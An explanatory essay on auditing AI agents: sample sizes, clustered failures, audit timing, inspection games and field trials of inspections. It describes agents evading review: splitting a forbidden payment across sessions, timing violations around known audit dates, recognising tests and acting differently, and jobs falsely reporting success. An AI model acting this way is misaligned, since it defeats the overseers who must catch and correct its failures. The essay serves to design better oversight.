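A search can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant documents. If the lawyers had found only 500 relevant documents and the sample gave the same elusion rate, they would still have missed about 4,500 and found just 10% of the total. They therefore need to compare the number they missed with the number they found. A firm that samples its agents' unflagged sessions should do the same before it concludes that its screening software works well.

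*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a New York case involving about three million emails, was one of the first in which an American court accepted this kind of software. The defendant's plan included reading 2,399 random documents that the software had rejected, to look for highly relevant ones. If none had turned up, the rule of three would still have allowed for up to about 3,750 among three million rejected documents. Many of those might be copies or add little to the evidence, but one important email can decide a case, and a random sample is unlikely to contain it.

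The people who read the sample also know that the software rejected these documents, so they may read them less carefully. Mixing in some documents that other lawyers have already judged relevant would make it less obvious which ones the software rejected, and would show how many relevant documents the readers overlook.

### Failures that come in clusters

The sample-size formulas assume that each reviewed output is a separate draw. This isn't true when a reviewer reads whole sessions and harmful actions tend to occur together. The usual correction divides the number of actions by

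1 + (m − 1)·ρ

Here m is the number of actions per session, and ρ measures how alike the actions in one session are, from 0 (no more alike than actions from different sessions) to 1 (all the same). If a reviewer reads 20 sessions of 20 actions each and ρ is 0.1, her 400 actions estimate the rate about as precisely as 138 independently sampled actions would.

In the extreme case, the actions in a session are either all fine or all bad. A reviewer who examines 3,000 actions in 150 sessions and finds no problems then has only 150 independent observations. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 2% on the share of bad sessions, instead of 0.1% on the share of bad actions.

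Clustering also affects whether a reviewer finds the failure at all. Suppose the day's 10,000 actions come from 500 sessions and all 10 harmful ones are in the same session. If the reviewer reads 20 complete sessions, she has a 4% chance of picking that session. If she reads 400 individual actions from across the day, she has a 34% chance of seeing at least one of the harmful ones.

However, a harmful action may look harmless without the rest of the session. A file transfer can seem routine until the reviewer sees that the user asked the agent to keep the file private. If she recognises more than about 10% of harmful actions on their own, sampling single actions is more likely to reveal the problem than sampling whole sessions, even if she would always recognise it in a complete session. Below that rate, she should read whole sessions.

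Failures can also cluster in time. A clean sample taken before a software update gives no assurance about what the agent does afterwards, however many outputs people reviewed. The firm should therefore restart its count of reviewed outputs after each update.

Some harm isn't visible in any single output. A recruitment system might reject women slightly more often than equally qualified men, even though each rejection looks reasonable. A firm needs about 1,600 decisions for each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 50% and 45% at the usual 5% significance level. Software can count all of these decisions, so nobody has to read them one by one. People are more useful for judging whether the groups are comparable and what explains the difference.

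An agent might also split one forbidden payment into two permitted ones in separate sessions. If a reviewer would recognise the problem only by seeing both, a random 4% sample of sessions has a 0.16% chance of including the pair. The firm could instead choose 4% of its customers at random and review everything the agents did for those customers during the week. Any two sessions for the same customer would then have a 4% chance of being reviewed together. This wouldn't help with links between customers, such as payments from different accounts to the same recipient, so software would have to group sessions by recipient before sampling.

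## When to audit and whether to announce it

A firm that has decided how many outputs to review still has to choose when to review them. The reviewer in the running example could check 400 actions every day or 12,000 in one audit at the end of each month. The total is the same, but the timing changes the detection delay.

### How spacing affects the detection delay

Suppose a firm audits every T days, and each audit has a probability q of finding a failure that exists at the time. A failure that starts at a random moment waits T/2 days on average for the next audit. Finding it takes 1/q audits on average, so 1/q − 1 of them miss it, and each miss adds another T days. The average delay is therefore

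T/2 + T × (1/q − 1) = T × (1/q − 1/2)

With an audit every 30 days and q = 0.8, the average delay is 22.5 days.

If the firm spreads the same sample evenly over the 30 days, the daily shares together still have a 20% chance of missing the failure. Each day's share therefore has a 0.2^(1/30), or 94.78%, chance of missing it and a 5.22% chance of finding it. With T = 1 and q = 0.0522, the formula gives a delay of about 18.6 days.

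| Chance that a monthly audit finds the failure | Average delay with one audit a month | Average delay with the same sample spread over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85 days | 84 days |
| 80% | 22.5 days | 18.6 days |
| 99% | 15.3 days | 6.5 days |

Spreading reviews out over time helps most when an audit almost always finds the failure, because most of the delay in finding it is then the wait for the next audit. When audits usually miss the failure, the firm needs more or better reviews, and their timing hardly matters.

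The formula assumes that the failure continues at a steady rate until someone finds it, and that the monthly audit samples recent outputs. If the auditor samples outputs from the whole month instead, a failure that began three days ago can appear in only about a tenth of her sample. The average delay then rises to 33.6 days, which is 15 days longer than with daily reviews because she examines the same outputs an average of 15 days later.

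The formula is also right only if each audit has an independent 80% chance of finding a given failure. But q = 0.8 could mean that auditors always recognise four kinds of failure out of five and never recognise the fifth, however often they look. They would then find the first four kinds after 15 days on average, and a different auditor or method would help more than another audit of the same kind.

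A concentrated audit gives people time for work that doesn't fit into a short daily review, such as reading whole sessions, following one customer's case from start to finish, or checking whether a file that the agent reported saving exists. Forty hours of auditing a month, spread evenly, is only 80 minutes a day, which may not be enough for one long session. In the example, the monthly audit has the shorter delay if this extra depth raises its chance of finding the failure from 80% to more than 89%. A firm can also do both, with a small daily sample and a thorough audit every few months.

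### When a delay does damage

The spacing of audits matters most for harm that builds up day by day. A faulty rule that overcharges ten customers a day affects about 225 of them before the monthly audits find it, and about 186 if the firm reviews a little every day. The firm can refund all of them. But if the fault exposes ten customers' medical records a day, about 39 more people lose privacy under the monthly schedule, and the firm can't restore it. Neither schedule helps with a single irreversible act, such as deleting a database that has no backup.

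A sudden failure often follows a change the firm knows about, such as a new model. Suppose the firm adds an audit soon after each update, once the agents have produced enough outputs to sample. That audit finds 80% of the failures the update caused. The regular monthly audits find the remaining 20% after another 22.5 days on average. The average time to find a failure therefore falls to about 4.5 days, plus the time needed to collect the sample.

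A new tool, wider permissions, a new kind of work for the agent, or a complaint is also a good reason for an extra audit. A complaint points to a particular failure, so the auditor can search for similar cases instead of drawing a random sample.

Slow drift has no start date that could trigger an audit. If the share of harmful actions in the running example doubled over a year, the average number the reviewer catches each day would rise from 0.32 to 0.64, which nobody would notice from one day to the next. Her total over 20 working days would rise from about 6 to about 13. Regular audits can reveal the drift if auditors use the same method each time and compare the results with those from a year ago as well as last month's.

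Live alerts are much faster, and OpenAI aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes. However, these alerts cover only failures that the software detects.

### How long failures went unnoticed in one agent system

Few organisations publish how long their agents' failures stayed hidden. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports these times for a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 failures that continued while every automated check passed. They stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. A person reading the output discovered about 70% of them, for example because a daily digest looked shallow or a report hadn't arrived.

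In one case, a fault fed error messages into a language model as if they were news. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face that never happened, and the system delivered it as a routine report. The report had the expected form, so nothing triggered an alert.

The 60-day case involved failing backups to an external drive. The 60-day figure overstates the time to discovery, because Wu had already spent several weeks looking for the cause. The operating system was blocking the diagnostic tools too, which returned empty results that looked normal.

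The assistant also had a daily automated audit, which ran 827 checks by the end of the study. When Wu tested the audit against 15 of the failures, it would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. With the checks Wu added after each failure, it could stop 13 of the 15 from happening again. The audit had missed 12 failures because nobody had thought to check that aspect of the system. For new kinds of failure, q was close to zero, so running the same audit every hour would have made little difference.

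Wu then built a program, described in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), that reads the assistant's output every day, much as a user would. Its fixed rules caught all six known examples of false but plausible output, but none of four new ones. It couldn't have caught 16 of the 24 failures in an enlarged collection, because they left no trace in the text. It raised no alarms during 12 days of live use, but Wu rightly doesn't count this as a success, since there may have been nothing to find.

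A later fault lasted about five months despite the daily checks. Two jobs saved 327 notes without their content and reported success each time. The owner found the fault during an unrelated check, when a count that should have been positive came out as zero.

These times come from a single system with one unusually attentive owner. Wu and an AI assistant classified the failures without an independent check. The study leaves out problems that the tests caught straight away, so people probably noticed less than 70% of all failures. It also leaves out failures that nobody has found yet, and these may have lasted longest. Still, the results are a good reason to have someone regularly use an agent's output as a customer would. Wu sets aside 30 minutes a week for this.

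### The inspection game

People can plan around an audit, whereas accidental faults occur regardless of when it is scheduled. Game theorists study this planning as an *inspection game* between an inspector with limited resources and an operator who may be tempted to break the rules.

Suppose a company that runs an AI system can gain g by cutting corners, for instance by hiring too few reviewers. If an audit takes place, it catches the company, which then forfeits the gain and loses a further amount f. When the probability of an audit is a, the company can expect to gain

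(1 − a) × g − a × f

from cutting corners. This is negative when a is greater than g/(g + f), so an audit probability above that level deters a company that cares only about money.

If the company could save €50,000 through a violation and would lose €450,000 if caught, the audit probability has to exceed 10% to deter it. If it would lose only €50,000, the probability has to exceed 50%. An audit may also miss the violation. If it finds violations with probability q, the audit probability has to exceed g/(q × (g + f)), where g is the saving and f is the loss if caught. With q = 0.5, the threshold rises to 20% in the first case. In the second, the company would break even on average even if an audit were certain, so the penalty or the quality of the audit has to increase to deter it.

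Once companies comply, the inspector is tempted to stop auditing, because audits find nothing and look like a waste of money. But if she stops, companies gain from cutting corners again. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) discusses what happens when the inspector announces her strategy and commits to it. She could publish the share of companies that she will audit each year and keep to it even when she finds nothing.

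Auditors can announce the rate of audits without announcing the dates. A company that knows the date can stop a violation just before the auditor arrives, so the audit finds nothing. It can also start a violation just after an audit. With monthly audits and q = 0.8, that violation would last 37.5 days on average, compared with 22.5 for a fault that starts at a random time.

Krieger (2008) analyses a game in which the inspector wants to detect a violation quickly and the operator wants to delay detection. No pair of fixed plans is stable, because one side could always do better by changing its timing, so both have to choose their timing at random.

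The drawback of random dates is that they make the gaps between audits uneven, and an accidental failure is more likely to start in a long gap than in a short one. The following schedules all average one audit every 30 days, again with q = 0.8.

| Schedule | Average delay for an accidental failure | When a company can be sure that no audit is coming |
|---|---|---|
| The same date every month | 22.5 days | Every day except that date |
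| One random day in each month | 24.5 days | From the audit until the end of the month |
| A 1-in-30 chance every day | 37 days | Never |

Auditing on one random day each month makes the date hard to predict and adds only two days to the average delay, which seems a reasonable tradeoff. An occasional second audit in the same month would stop companies from relaxing after the first.

### What field trials of inspection found

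In *Monitoring Corruption*, the economist Benjamin Olken (2007) tested the threat of an audit in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen areas learned that government auditors would definitely examine their project. Elsewhere, the chance of an audit was about 4%. After construction, engineers dug samples from the roads, surveyed local prices and interviewed workers to estimate what each road had actually cost.

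In the villages without the extra audits, about 28% of the reported spending on roads was missing. Announcing the audits reduced this by about eight percentage points, though the estimate is fairly imprecise and ranges from about five to nine points depending on the analysis. The threat of an audit seems to have produced the effect, since villages that auditors also visited during construction did no better than those they visited only afterwards.

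In the simple inspection game, an audit that is sure to happen and catches every violation deters everyone who would lose anything by being caught. Yet about 20% of the spending was still missing in the audited villages. Auditors reported problems in 90% of these villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, and prosecutions were rare. Audits have little deterrent effect if the irregularities they find have few consequences.

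Some officials may also have changed how they benefited from the project. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on it, and the auditors didn't check who was hired. Olken thinks this was probably another form of corruption, but the officials may have wanted workers they trusted. A company whose auditors examine only payments might similarly neglect its customers' privacy.

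Audits may also weaken other kinds of oversight. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), a reanalysis of the same experiment, found that encouraging villagers to monitor the project reduced missing spending only where no audit was planned. Users of an AI service might likewise report fewer problems once they know that auditors are checking. This would be a loss, since people reading the output found most of the failures in Wu's system.

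*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) measured the effect of completed inspections by comparing 409 Californian workplaces randomly picked for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. Injury rates fell by 9.4% in the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The published confidence intervals appear to use a logarithmic scale. Converted to percentages, they run from about 2% to 16% for injury rates and from 8% to 40% for costs.

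Both groups had been eligible for inspection, so the threat of inspection beforehand can't easily explain the difference. Inspectors may have pointed out hazards that managers then fixed, or managers may have become more careful for fear of another visit. The first explanation would apply to AI audits even where nobody is trying to break the rules.

More inspections don't always help much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where an environmental regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. The regulator normally inspected half of all plants less than once a year, but could inspect those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In the experiment, it had to assign the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random inspections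 found fewer extreme polluters than those the regulator had targeted itself.

Simulations by Duflo and colleagues suggest that targeted inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure depends on their model of how the regulator and the plants behave, although they estimated the model from the experiment. The regulator had poor information about pollution, so better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. These findings support concentrating AI audits on outputs and companies that look risky, alongside a baseline random sample.

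The auditor's independence also matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* describes a related trial in Gujarat, which found that letting plants choose and pay their own auditors encouraged false emissions reports. Independent auditors reported more accurately. AI developers who select and pay their auditors create a similar conflict of interest.

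None of these trials compared announced inspections with surprise ones, so the case for hiding the date rests mainly on the theory. Olken's results do support announcing that an audit will happen.

### Deterring companies and checking models

The people in these trials could lose money, status or an election. Developers and deployers of AI are in a similar position, so a credible audit with penalties could persuade them to hire more reviewers or test an update more carefully. A fine for the developer doesn't deter the model in the same way. Audit results change a model's behaviour only if they shape its training, for instance when the developer retrains it on the failures auditors found.

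Such training could make the failures less common, but it could also teach the model to avoid them only when a situation resembles an audit. This is a realistic concern because developers and outside evaluators have reported that recent models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do.

Auditing the logs of real work largely avoids this problem. The agent has finished the work before anyone decides which sessions to read, so the sessions contain no artificial details that could reveal a test. The firm should still keep its audit schedule and selection rules out of any files and messages that the agent can read. Otherwise the agent might work out which actions people are likely to examine.

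Logs also let an auditor announce a visit without revealing which days she will examine. She can give the company a month's notice, so that the right staff are available, and choose random days from the past six months only when she arrives. By then, the company can't change what its agents did on those days. If it keeps logs for only six months, the minimum under the EU's AI Act, a yearly audit can examine only the second half of the year.

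The logs have to be complete and unaltered for this to work, and the auditor shouldn't rely on a program to confirm this. Wu found that one checker in the assistant's software would have reported the audit log as intact even if someone had deleted all of it. Wu therefore tests each safeguard by deliberately causing the problem it is meant to detect. One of these tests showed that 67 of the system's automated checks had been passing for months without checking anything.
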